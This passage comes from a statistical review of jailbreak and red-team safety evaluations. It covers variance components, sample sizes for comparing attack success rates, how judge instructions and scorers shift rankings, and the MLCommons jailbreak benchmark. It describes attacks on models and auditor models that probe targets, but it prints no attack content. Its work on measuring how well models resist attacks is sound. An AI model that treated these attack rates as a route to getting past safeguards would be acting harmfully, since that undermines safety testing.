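The components are less certain than the mean squares, because estimating them usually means subtracting one mean square from another. In the tutorial's simulation with three language-model graders and 120 pieces of student writing, the component for the graders' strictness was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The component for the interaction between graders and pieces of writing was 0.154, with a much narrower interval, from 0.126 to 0.191, because the 120 pieces gave it 238 degrees of freedom.

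Judges' overall strictness cancels when models are compared, so the huge uncertainty about it doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking still depends on the interaction between model and judge, and adding requests doesn't make the estimate of that interaction much more precise. When a facet has few conditions, the tutorial suggests reporting intervals, using Bayesian estimation, or treating the facet as fixed and narrowing the claim.

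### Resampling the requests

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. To find out how much the components depend on the choice of requests, the tester can:

1. Draw 60 requests at random from the pilot's 60, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Copy every row for each request drawn, including all its models, attacks, responses and judges.
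3. Give repeated requests new code numbers, so the software treats them as separate requests.
4. Fit the formula again and save the components.
5. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of each component's values.

Copying all of a request's rows together preserves the correlations among its verdicts. AIMS Foundations' tool uses the same procedure but draws models instead of requests.

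The resulting intervals leave out the uncertainty from having few models, attacks and judges. Resampling the judges too would not solve this, because three draws from three judges all pick the same judge one time in nine. The procedure also slightly overstates the model component, because each resample adds more sampling error to the models' averages. The excess is about equal to the requests' contribution to the relative error variance. The tester can estimate it by comparing the average of the resamples with the original result, then subtract it (own derivation).

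### Success rates near zero

The formula treats verdicts of 0 and 1 as ordinary numbers, so its components describe variation in percentages. The alternative is to model the log-odds of a harmful verdict, also called the logit scale. In the April version of Messing's safety analysis, the choice of scale changed most of the shares, including the judge-by-response figure mentioned earlier:

| Source of variation | Percentage scale | Log-odds scale |
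|---|---|---|
| Judge × response | 44.2% | 87.0% |
| Repeats and other residual variation | 28.5% | 1.8% |
| Response, within a hazard category | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| Hazard category | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Response × wording | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Other | 1.2% | 1.2% |

A log-odds model sets the residual variance by convention to π²/3, or about 3.29, rather than estimating it. If 3.29 is 1.8% of the total, the judge-by-response variance is about 159 and its standard deviation is 12.6. A shift of one standard deviation would raise a judge's chance of flagging a response from 50% to more than 99.999% (own calculation). Such an extreme value probably means that the judges nearly always repeated their verdicts on most responses, since log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 0% or 100%.

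The percentage scale is still the right one for planning a comparison of success rates. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, dividing the variance in this way requires only that models and items are sampled independently, not that their effects are normally distributed. The division is therefore still valid at low success rates, but intervals that assume normal effects become unreliable. The error variance also differs between models, because a single verdict has variance p(1 − p) for a model with success rate p. This is 0.16 at a 20% success rate and about 0.01 at 1%, so an error component averaged over two such models can be wrong for both.

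Messing considers the percentage scale adequate for rates between 30% and 70%, and recommends a log-odds model as a check on more extreme rates. The simulations that support Messing's method did not cover rates below 10% or above 90%. They therefore left out rates like the one in Messing's own safety data, in which 94% of verdicts were "safe", and most of the rates Franco measured on commercial models.

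Shares of variance don't carry over from one success rate to another, even if the attacks work the same way. Suppose half of the attacks raise a model's log-odds by 0.5 and the other half lower them by 0.5:

| Starting success rate | Rates under the two kinds of attack | Variance due to attacks | Share of the variance of one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% and 62% | 0.015 | 6.0% |
| 5% | 3.1% and 8.0% | 0.0006 | 1.1% |
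| 1% | 0.6% and 1.6% | 0.00003 | 0.2% |

(Illustrative, own calculation.)

The variance on the log-odds scale is 0.25 in every row, but the share on the percentage scale falls by a factor of about 25. A pilot on easily broken models therefore can't provide components for a test of resistant ones. If no better pilot is possible, the tester can fit a log-odds model, lower its average to the expected success rate, simulate verdicts from it, and calculate the percentage-scale components from those verdicts. NIST has demonstrated models of this family, called generalized linear mixed models, on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. The simulation's accuracy depends on the fitted model, and a fitted model with a standard deviation of 12.6 would be a poor basis for planning.

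### How large a pilot?

The April version of Messing's paper describes three sizes of pilot, measured in calls to a model:

| Design | Calls | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| 30 items × 2 wordings × 3 repeats | 180 | Roughly which of these three sources varies most |
| 30 items × 3 wordings × 5 repeats | 450 | First estimates of the same components |
| 30 items × 3 wordings × 3 temperatures × 3 judges × 5 repeats | 4,050 | Differences between judges as well, with forecasts accurate to about 20–30% |

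The 180-call pilot costs less than a dollar, but it uses only two wordings. That leaves one degree of freedom, so its estimate of the variance due to wording is very imprecise. Messing tested the 4,050-call pilot, which cost $16, against a 54,000-call study of political leaning. The pilot correctly identified the largest source of variation for both scoring methods. Its forecast of the variance was within 5.8% when judges compared two responses, but 25.5% too low when they rated one response from 1 to 5. The pilot used a subset of the full study's data, so a forecast for new data would probably be less accurate.

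Thirty items is a small sample when harmful responses are rare. If 6% of responses are harmful, a sample of 30 contains about two on average and has a 16% chance of containing none (own calculation).

Messing designed these pilots to study one layer of an evaluation at a time, either the models under test or the judges, not to rank models. An analysis of judges, like the one in the safety study, has no separate terms for model:request, model:attack or model:judge, which a ranking depends on. A 180-call pilot can help a tester choose the judge's instructions, but estimating the error in a ranking requires a pilot closer to the example with 17,280 verdicts. The tester could reduce that example to 3,600 responses and 10,800 verdicts (own calculation) by collecting second responses for only 15 of the 60 requests, since REML can handle the imbalance.

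The "models" in the tutorial's title are graders, and the "prompts" are wordings of the grading instructions, so its advice also concerns the judging layer. It recommends six to ten wordings because they are easy to add. In its simulated data, one grader with one wording had a coefficient of 0.74. Running that combination five times raised the coefficient only to 0.78, while four calls spread over two graders and two wordings raised it to 0.88. The component sizes were chosen for the simulation, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic, not the behavior of real graders.

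Messing's use of three to five repeats in every pilot is compatible with the tutorial's assessment that repeated runs have little value. Repeats in a pilot measure how noisy single verdicts are, and the tutorial's example used five runs for that purpose. If the noise is small, the main test can omit the repeats.

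## How many requests, attacks, responses and judges does a comparison need?

The number of requests needed is easiest to calculate when only the requests vary and the tester claims nothing about other attacks or judges. It then depends on the two models' attack success rates and on how often the models differ on the same request. The tester accounts for attacks and judges afterwards, using the variance components from a pilot study.

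### Telling two success rates apart

Researchers usually plan for a 5% significance level and 80% power. At a 5% significance level, a test wrongly reports a difference between two equally safe models 5% of the time. With 80% power, it detects a real difference of the planned size 80% of the time. If each model gets its own independent set of requests, the number needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

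where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. To tell 15% from 20%, a tester needs 7.85 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 requests per model (own calculation).

Giving both models the same requests usually reduces this number. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of video question answering, notes that items on which two systems get the same verdict carry no information about which is better. Only the *discordant* items count, meaning those on which the verdicts differ. If d is the share of discordant requests, the formula becomes

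n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Share of requests on which the verdicts differ | Requests needed to tell 15% from 20% |
|---|---|
| 5%, the least possible with a 5-point gap | 150 |
| 10% | 310 |
| 15% | 460 |
| 20% | 620 |
| 29%, if the models' verdicts are unrelated | 900 |

(Own calculation.)

Pairing therefore halves the number of requests needed when the models differ on 15% of them, but saves nothing when their verdicts are unrelated. The tester has to estimate d, the share of requests on which the models differ, from a pilot or an earlier run.

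In an exact paired test, five discordant requests that all favor the same model give a p-value of 0.0625, so a significant result needs at least six. *SudoBench* (2026), an authorization benchmark for AI agents, has 45 scenarios and publishes the smallest significant difference for each possible number of discordant ones. With so few scenarios, no gap below 13 percentage points can be significant (own calculation).

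The gap between two systems' scores also can't exceed the share of items on which their results differ. *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark outside safety, has about 26 test items in each language. If two systems differ on a quarter of those items, their scores can be at most 25 points apart, but the gap would have to be 34 points to be significant at the stricter 1% level. *PolyRoute* therefore doesn't rank systems by language.

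Testers who rank many models may also want a stricter significance level, because more comparisons mean more chances of a false alarm. Eight models make 28 pairs, and dividing the 5% significance level among them roughly doubles the number of requests needed (own calculation).

These numbers assume independent requests, so a tester who writes several wordings of each request has to multiply the numbers by the design effect. They also apply only to the attack and judge used in the test. Franco's 7,826 requests were plenty by this standard, since about 1,700 would separate two models' success rates of 8.19% and 5.76% (own calculation, treating attempts as independent). But which model ranked higher depended on the judges' voting rule.

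### When successes are rare

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that telling a rate of 0.5% from one of 1% takes 4,670 requests per model, or 3,679 with a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. By the same paper's calculations, even a one-sided test would have only 22.6% power with AdvBench's 520 requests and 18.7% with HarmBench's 400. Among the benchmarks listed in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, AIR-Bench 2024 would be large enough, with 5,694 items.

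Pairing can help here too. If every request that breaks the safer model also breaks the other one, about 1,600 shared requests are enough. A judge's false alarms increase the number needed. If the judge catches every harmful response but also flags 1% of each model's safe responses, the measured rates become about 1.5% and 2.0%, and the number of requests needed with separate sets rises from 4,700 to about 11,000 (own calculations).

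If a model's true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The 95% upper limit on the rate after zero successes is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Zero successes in 520 tests gives a limit of 0.57%. A two-sided 95% interval has a slightly higher upper limit, about 3.7/n.

Putting an upper limit on one model's attack success rate takes far fewer requests than comparing two models. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no successes in 299 requests is below 5%. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test the size of AdvBench (520 requests) would still produce no successes 59.4% of the time, and bringing that below 5% would take about 3,000 requests. Two models that both show no successes can't be ranked, and neither can two models with 0 and 5 successes in 520 requests each, because that difference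 is not significant at the 5% level (own calculation).

A tester can also look for stronger attacks. If an attack raises the two models' rates to 25% and 50%, about 55 requests per model will separate them (own calculation). The comparison then measures resistance to that attack, which may differ from resistance to weaker ones.

When an attack adapts to the model's answers, the number of prompts no longer measures the size of the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* counts an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the last, as having run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or seed. A single trial can still be very informative. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a campaign breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time. One failed campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean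 results from a fixed list of prompts that each break unsafe models 0.1% of the time and acceptable ones 0.05% of the time.

### A worked D-study

If the claim extends to other attacks and judges, the tester needs a D-study. The components below are illustrative and apply to a test with one response per prompt, in which every judge grades the same responses.

| Source of variation | Component | Divide by |
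|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.0025 | Nothing: this is the signal |
| Model × request | 0.020 | Requests |
| Model × attack | 0.003 | Attacks |
| Model × judge | 0.0004 | Judges |
| Response-level remainder | 0.060 | Requests × attacks |
| Judge-level remainder | 0.020 | Requests × attacks × judges |

The square root of each component gives its typical size in percentage points. True success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points across models. A single attack typically shifts one model's rate relative to the others by about 5.5 points, and a single judge shifts it by 2 points. The response-level remainder contains chance variation in the response and models' weaknesses to one attack on one request. The judge-level remainder contains the judges' disagreements over particular responses. To keep the example short, it also includes the smaller interactions between judges, models and either requests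 or attacks, which would in fact shrink more slowly than the rest of it.

For 100 requests, 10 attacks and one judge, the calculation has four steps.

1. Divide each error component by its number of conditions: 0.020/100 = 0.0002, 0.003/10 = 0.0003, 0.0004/1 = 0.0004, 0.060/1,000 = 0.00006 and 0.020/1,000 = 0.00002.
2. Add the results to get the relative error variance, 0.00098.
3. Divide the signal by the signal plus the error. The generalizability coefficient is 0.0025/0.00348, or 0.72.
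4. Double the error variance and take the square root, which gives a standard error of 4.4 points for the gap between two models. A true gap of 5 points is 1.13 standard errors, and a normally distributed error is large enough to reverse it 13% of the time.

| Requests / attacks / judges | Responses per model | Coefficient | Standard error of the gap | Chance of misordering two models 5 points apart |
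|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 1 / 1 | 100 | 0.36 | 9.4 points | 30% |
| 1,000 / 1 / 1 | 1,000 | 0.42 | 8.4 points | 28% |
| 100 / 10 / 1 | 1,000 | 0.72 | 4.4 points | 13% |
| 100 / 10 / 3 | 1,000 | 0.78 | 3.7 points | 9% |
| 300 / 20 / 3 | 6,000 | 0.87 | 2.7 points | 3% |

(Illustrative, own calculation.)

Using ten times as many requests barely improves the first design. Spreading the same 1,000 responses across ten attacks instead cuts the chance of a wrong order by more than half. Collecting more responses to each prompt helps much less. Five responses per prompt in the 100/10/1 design would lower that chance from 13% to 12% at best and require five times as many responses and verdicts (own calculation).

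Showing that two models differ significantly also takes more data than ranking them correctly. The 300/20/3 design ranks two models 5 points apart correctly 97% of the time, but finds a statistically significant difference only 46% of the time (own calculation). Anand defines the smallest detectable difference as 1.96 standard errors of the gap, but a true gap of that size is significant only about half the time. For 80% power, the gap must be 2.8 standard errors.

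If the tester cares only about these ten attacks, the model-by-attack term of 0.0003 counts as signal. In the 100/10/1 design, the signal then rises to 0.0028 and the error falls to 0.00068, so the coefficient becomes 0.0028/0.00348, or 0.80. The chance of misordering two models whose rates under these ten attacks differ by 5 points is 9% (own calculation).

With one fixed attack and one fixed judge, the required number of requests is similar to the earlier sample sizes. These components imply that two models 5 points apart differ on about 20% of requests, so about 630 requests give 80% power (own calculation). The 1,000 requests in the second row of the table are therefore enough to rank the models under one attack and one judge, but far from enough to rank their resistance to attacks in general.

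### Which facet sets the limit

A tester can find which facet limits the coefficient most by dividing each facet's variance component by the number of conditions planned for it and looking for the largest result. In the 100/1/1 design, attacks contribute 0.003, judges 0.0004 and requests 0.0002. With one attack and one judge, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.003 + 0.0004), or 0.42, however many requests are added, and it already rounds to 0.42 at 1,000 requests.

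With ten attacks, the attack term falls to 0.0003, and the term for the single judge becomes the largest by a small margin. With three judges, the attack term is the largest again. The next table starts from a design with 100 requests, 10 attacks and 3 judges and shows the effect of doubling each facet under different variance components.

| Components | 100/10/3 | Twice the requests | Twice the attacks | Twice the judges |
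|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9% | 7% | 6% | 8% |
| Model × judge raised to 0.004 | 21% | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| Model × request raised to 0.060, response-level remainder cut to 0.020 | 14% | 10% | 12% | 13% |

(Chance of misordering two models 5 points apart. Illustrative, own calculation.)

The judge component in the second row is lower than the 0.006 calculated earlier for Nguyen and colleagues' three judges, one of which was keyword matching. A mismatched panel could therefore easily make judges the limiting factor. The third row describes models that are each weak on different subjects. Peh and colleagues report a similar pattern in tests of human work, where people's scores depend heavily on which tasks they get, so a dependable score needs many tasks.

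Gringras found an extreme case in a comparison of models on four safety benchmarks, where the interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the random variance. If this interaction caused nearly all of the error in the ranking, raising the coefficient from 0.25 to 0.80 would take about 48 benchmarks (own calculation from a very uncertain estimate). Adding questions to the existing four would barely raise it.

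Anand measured how far judges and questions can replace each other in general tests of answer quality. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for chat models, reaching a coefficient of 0.75 took either two judges with 30 questions or one judge with 77. One judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of questions, because the limit for a single judge was 0.798.

These results depended on the scoring instructions. Reaching a coefficient of 0.80 with 30 questions took 18 judges under a generic 0-to-5 rubric, but three under MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a 1-to-10 scale and include reference answers for some questions. The choice of judges also mattered. With the generic rubric and a slightly different set of systems and questions, the number needed fell from 25 to five when Anand left out a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. A jailbreak tester should therefore improve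 the rubric and drop unsuitable judges before adding more.

Anand also asked judges which of two answers was better instead of asking for scores. One judge was enough with this method, but systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first, so each pair needed judging in both orders. A jailbreak tester could compare responses this way to rank models by harmfulness, but this would not produce a success rate.

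### The cheapest design for a target

Stanford AIMS Lab describes the choice of design as an optimization problem in which the tester finds the numbers of items and raters that give the highest coefficient for each budget. The tester can also set a target coefficient and find the design that meets it with the smallest budget.

Suppose the target is a 5% chance of misordering two models 5 points apart. The standard error of the gap must then be about 3 points, which corresponds to an error variance of 0.00046. Suppose also that each response and each verdict costs one call to a model, and that nothing else costs money. The number of calls per model is

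calls = requests × attacks × (1 + judges)

For a given number of responses, the error is smallest when requests and attacks contribute equally to it. With the components from the worked example, that means about 6.7 requests for each attack (0.020/0.003).

| Judges | Requests | Attacks | Responses per model | Calls per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 660 | 99 | 65,340 | 130,680 |
| 2 | 161 | 25 | 4,025 | 12,075 |
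| 3 | 131 | 20 | 2,620 | 10,480 |
| 4 | 121 | 18 | 2,178 | 10,890 |

(Illustrative, own calculation.)

Using three judges is cheapest, though using two or four costs only slightly more. Using one costs more than ten times as much, because the model-by-judge term of 0.0004 then accounts for most of the permitted error and leaves little for the other sources.

Most testers will not have 20 suitable attacks. With ten, the design with the fewest calls has 322 requests and five judges, and it takes 19,320 calls, nearly twice as many as with 20 attacks. With six or fewer, no number of requests and judges can meet the target, because 0.003/6 is 0.0005, which is already more than 0.00046 (own calculations). A tester with so few attacks has to find more, accept more error or limit the claim to the attacks in the test.

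Calls are often a small part of the cost. Someone has to write and review each request, get each attack working and check each judge against human labels. If these set-up costs are much larger than the cost of calls, the best number of conditions for a facet is proportional to

√(component / cost of one more condition)

If setting up an attack costs 100 times as much as writing a request, the cheapest design has about 26 requests per attack instead of 6.7 (illustrative, own calculation). It uses fewer attacks and makes up some of the lost precision with more requests.

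Repeating calls to a judge, like repeating responses, is seldom a good use of the budget. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that part of the noise from calls depends only on the total number of calls, so repeating a call reduces that part no more than judging a new item does. In the simulated data of *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, repeating all 12 combinations of grader and wording five times raised the coefficient only from 0.93 to 0.94.

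Messing got a similar result with real answers to a general-knowledge test. At each budget, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of an allocation based on a D-study. Asking each question once worked better until the questions ran out. The D-study allocation then added new wordings, and at larger budgets its error was about half that of asking each question once.

### Messing's cost frontier

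Messing also calculated the cost and precision of 360 possible designs for the safety study described earlier. The simplest used 141 responses, one judge and one wording of the judge's instructions.

| Design | Cost | Standard error of the average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one wording | 1× | Baseline |
| Fewer responses, more varied judges | 1× | 9% lower |
| Three judges, three wordings | 9× | 49% lower |
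| Three judges, five wordings, eight repeats | 120× | About 5% lower still |

Making more than roughly 1,000 calls brought little further improvement. The design with three judges and three wordings needs 1,269 calls, slightly more than that (own calculation).

These percentages describe the precision of an average score, not of the ranking, because the judges' overall strictness doesn't affect the order of models. The worked example can be extended with variance components that are the same for every model (0.002 for judges, 0.020 for requests and 0.004 for attacks). Moving from one judge to three in the 100/10 design then reduces the standard error of a single model's success rate by 26%, from 6.0 to 4.4 points. The standard error of the gap between two models falls by only 15%, from 4.4 to 3.7 points (illustrative, own calculation).

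Adding judges could help a ranking more than Messing's percentages suggest, or hardly at all. The effect depends on the model-by-judge interaction, which the frontier leaves out.

### Starting sizes

The sample sizes below are for planning a first budget. Each should give 80% power at a 5% significance level with one response per prompt.

| Purpose | What the claim covers | Requests | Attacks | Judges | Responses per model | Verdicts per model |
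|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear differences: a 10-point gap | Similar requests, attacks and judges | 120 | 12 | 3 | 1,440 | 4,320 |
| Close models: a 5-point gap | Similar requests, attacks and judges | 380 | 57 | 8 | 21,660 | 173,280 |
| Close models: a 5-point gap | Similar requests, but only these attacks and judges | 170 | 10 | 3 | 1,700 | 5,100 |
| Very low success rates: 0.5% against 1% | Similar requests, but only this attack and judge | 4,700 | 1 | 1 | 4,700 | 4,700 |

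(Illustrative, own calculation.)

The first three rows use the components from the worked example and assume that every model is tested with the same requests, attacks and judges. They suit success rates of around 15%, and estimates from a pilot should replace the components as soon as possible. The last row uses the formula for separate sets of requests, so its figure is cautious for models tested on the same requests. It also assumes a judge with almost no false alarms.

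A well-funded tester could run the comparison in the first row. The MLCommons benchmark already has more requests than that row requires, with 264, and its 11 attacks are only one short. Nearly no one could run the comparison in the second row, mainly because few testers could assemble 57 attacks that differ enough to count separately. Limiting the claim to ten attacks and three judges lowers the cost of detecting the same 5-point gap to about 18% more than the first row's.

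The second row may also overstate the sample sizes needed, because close models often share weaknesses. If the model-by-request, model-by-attack and model-by-judge components were 0.010, 0.001 and 0.0002, then 215 requests, 21 attacks and four judges would be enough, or 4,515 responses per model instead of 21,660 (illustrative, own calculation). Because the required size depends so much on these components and a pilot estimates some of them poorly, the tester should repeat the calculation with the upper end of each component's interval before choosing a size.

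None of these sizes accounts for a bias that all the judges share, which puts a lower limit on the error no matter how large the test is.

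## How stable are published safety rankings, and how should close models be reported?

Public rankings often separate models by gaps that would take thousands of tests to confirm. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares 54 models on resistance to jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons. In December 2026 it put the chance that a single attempt succeeds at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If each model were tested on a separate set of requests, distinguishing Astra from Neon would take about 290 independent attempts per model, but distinguishing Astra from Sol would take about 3,500. On the biological version of the test, the rates for the two GPT models are 2.9% and 3.3%, and distinguishing them would take about 29,500 attempts per model (own calculations).

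Those numbers account only for random variation in the requests and responses. Several studies have measured how much model rankings also depend on the judge's instructions, the choice of benchmark and the attacking model.

### One judge, twelve sets of instructions

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave HarmBench's 400 requests to six models and collected one response per request from each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response under 12 versions of its instructions. The versions differed in whether the judge had to break a response into separate claims and check each one or give a single overall verdict, and in whether it was given the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings, and all 12 versions used the same definition of harm.

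| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Average over 12 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 14.1% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 26.2% |

(Averages are own calculations.)

DeepSeek's rate varied by 24.2 percentage points across the 12 versions, and by up to 20.1 points when only the wording changed. It still had the highest rate under every version, because a version that made the judge stricter with one model usually made it stricter with most of the others.

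Much of the movement came from copyright requests, which made up 100 of the 400. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between versions, while no other category's varied by more than 5.4. Copyright alone could therefore account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the six-model average moved (own calculation). A tester mainly interested in weapons or cybercrime would get much steadier rates by reporting copyright separately.

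### Kendall's tau

To compare the rankings from different versions, Zhang used *Kendall's tau*. It takes every pair of models and checks whether two rankings put the pair in the same order. With C pairs in the same order, D pairs in opposite orders and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, exactly reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. Six models make 15 pairs, so reversing one pair gives a tau of (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. Zhang's average tau was 0.89, with an interval from 0.80 to 0.96, so two versions disagreed on fewer than one pair in 15 on average (own calculation).

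In the published rates, only two pairs of models change order across versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a lower rate than GLM-5 under nine versions, a higher rate under two and the same rate under one. Kimi has a lower rate than Sonnet under 11 versions and a higher rate under one.

Zhang also reports a much more alarming figure, a "reversal" rate of 83.6% for GLM-5 and Sonnet. To get it, Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and counted the resamples in which any two of the 12 versions disagreed about the pair. This rate rises as a study adds versions, so it is not the chance that a single version gives the wrong order. If each of 12 versions independently had a 10% chance of reversing a pair, at least two would disagree 72% of the time (illustrative, own calculation). The high reversal rates still show which pairs are close. They all involve neighbors in the ranking, and the rate was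 at most 1% for every pair that included DeepSeek.

The table of rates also supports a small G-study with judge instructions as the only facet. The standard deviation is 8.8 points between models and 3.6 points for the interaction between model and instruction version. The generalizability coefficient is 0.85 for one version and 0.95 for the average of three (own calculations). Averaging over a few versions is therefore an easy way to make a ranking like this one more stable, although these figures assume that the judge model, requests and responses stay the same.

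The least stable comparison also involves a model judging its own output. Sonnet's rate was 3.8 points below GLM-5's on average when the instructions called for a claim-by-claim check, but the two models were level when the instructions called for an overall verdict (own calculation). Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't establish which instructions produced more accurate judgments.

In a second experiment, Zhang divided the 12 versions among three judge models, and the average tau fell to 0.74, or about two reversed pairs in 15. GLM-5 may have been a more lenient judge than Sonnet, although its average harmful rate of 14.2% made it look like the strictest. It received only the third wording of each combination, and Sonnet's average on those wordings was 17.0% (own calculation).

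### What a high tau can hide

Tau counts every pair of models equally, so pairs with obvious differences can outweigh the close pairs that people care about. Suppose a ranking has three models that are far apart and three close models whose order is random each time. Only three of the 15 pairs are in doubt, and two such rankings disagree on half of those three on average. The expected tau is 0.8, even though the order of the three close models is random (illustrative, own calculation). Adding a few very unsafe models to a study would raise tau further without making any close comparison more reliable.

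Sampling luck alone also lowers tau below 1. *BenchBrowser* (2026) measures this effect by drawing two separate samples from one benchmark and calculating tau between the rankings they produce. A study of judges could report the same baseline next to its own tau. If the rankings from two random halves of the requests have a tau of only 0.85, a tau of 0.85 between two judges' rankings is no evidence that the judges differ.

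To measure agreement among more than two rankings, researchers often use *Kendall's W*, which runs from 0 to 1 (identical rankings). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 12 models on four benchmarks covering three kinds of risk and found a W of 0.10. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed slightly less than chance would predict (own calculation). The benchmarks may measure unrelated kinds of safety, as the paper suggests. Noise probably hid some agreement too, because three of them used only 50 tests per model.

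### Why models in the middle move most

Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the effect of a benchmark's requests from the effect of its scorer, meaning the judge model and its instructions, scale and threshold. Thirteen open models answered each request from five safety benchmarks once, and all five benchmarks' scorers graded the same responses, giving 25 combinations of request set and scorer. Four of the models were standard, three had their refusal behavior deliberately removed, and six were fine-tuned versions.

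Changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the requests did, with median standard deviations of 15.5 and 9.9 points. The difference held for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive. One scorer was nearly useless for ranking because it flagged 97.4% of responses to its own benchmark's requests, while other scorers flagged about 12% to 45% of the same responses. The researchers excluded that scorer when they compared rankings, which left 20 combinations.

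They then ranked the 13 models in each combination and calculated the standard deviation of each model's rank. The standard deviation was at most 0.78 for the six most stable models. Gemma 2, for example, was always among the three safest, and two of the models without refusals were always among the four least safe. For the seven models in the middle, the standard deviation ranged from 1.30 to 2.57. The least stable was a finance model, whose rank varied by nine places.

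Some of this pattern comes from the arithmetic of ranks. The safest model can only drop in rank, and only if the gap between it and the next model closes. A model in the middle can move either way, and if its neighbors are 1 point apart, a 3-point change in its rate can move it three places. The finance model's rank is less stable than that. Its standard deviation of 2.57 places lies between the 2.0 expected from randomly shuffling seven adjacent places and the 3.7 expected from shuffling all 13 (own calculation).

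Scorers disagreed most about gray areas, such as a refusal followed by a long explanation or a general account of how something harmful works. A model that refuses nearly all prompts, or nearly none, produces few such responses.

Nine of the 13 models are modified versions of existing models, so the set is also less varied than 13 separately developed models would be. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a public leaderboard with thousands of entries, many of them built from a few base models. Treating such entries as independent makes results look more precise than they are.

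Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. Model rankings from different benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy, so a privacy ranking may apply only to the benchmark that produced it.

Model rankings can change with how ambiguous responses are counted and how the test software is set up. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ranked small language models with ambiguous responses counted in different ways or left out. The rankings shifted substantially on HarmBench and two other benchmarks, but stayed fairly stable on Simple Safety Tests, where fewer responses were ambiguous. When *SafetyRepro* (2026) varied the settings of the software that runs and scores a test, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters appeared in all six possible orders on one benchmark.

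### The model that asks the questions

Some safety tests use an *auditor*, a language model that converses with the target and tries to draw out unsafe behavior. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores from such a test depended on the target, the auditor and the judge. It used eight Norwegian scenarios, repeated each combination ten times, and included both ordinary targets and versions with refusals removed.

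They report a *partial eta squared* for each factor. This is the variation due to that factor, divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained remainder:

partial η² = SS(factor) / (SS(factor) + SS(remainder))

| Factor | Partial η² | 95% interval | Approximate share of all variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.52 | 0.41–0.62 | 39% |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 0.21–0.39 | 14% |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.18–0.34 | 12% |
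| Remainder | – | – | 36% |

(The last column is an own calculation that treats the factors as balanced, which they were not quite.)

The three published values have different denominators, so they are not shares of a whole and add up to 1.05. The target mattered most, as it should in a useful test. Its value is partly due to including models with their refusals removed, but Gautam and colleagues report similar results for the ordinary targets alone.

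The analysis had no separate terms for interactions, such as the one between target and auditor, so its residual mixes random noise with any interactions that could reorder the targets. Those interactions may matter most for a ranking. The analysis also used the same eight scenarios throughout, so it can't estimate how much the order would change with others.

Gautam and colleagues attributed most disagreement between judges to differences in the general level of their scores, which cancel when targets are compared. The auditor's effect did not cancel in the same way. A very strong auditor pushed all the ordinary targets toward the lowest scores and nearly erased the differences between them, while a weak one put too little pressure on any of them. Jailbreak attacks can have the same effect. If an attack succeeds 98% of the time on one model and 99% on another, the results are weak evidence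 of which is safer.

### The MLCommons results

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, published in October 2026, is a useful test case because it describes its design in detail. Maple and colleagues chose models by download count, allowing one per developer in each of two size classes. Ten models qualified and eight completed the test. Three of those eight have at most 31 billion parameters. Each model received 264 plain requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, and then the same requests under 11 attacks.

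The average unsafe rate rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. Maple and colleagues call this difference, here 7.57 points, the *Resilience Gap*. It was concentrated in the three smaller models, whose mean gap was about 21 points. This implies a mean of roughly zero for the five larger models (own calculation). Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than on plain requests.

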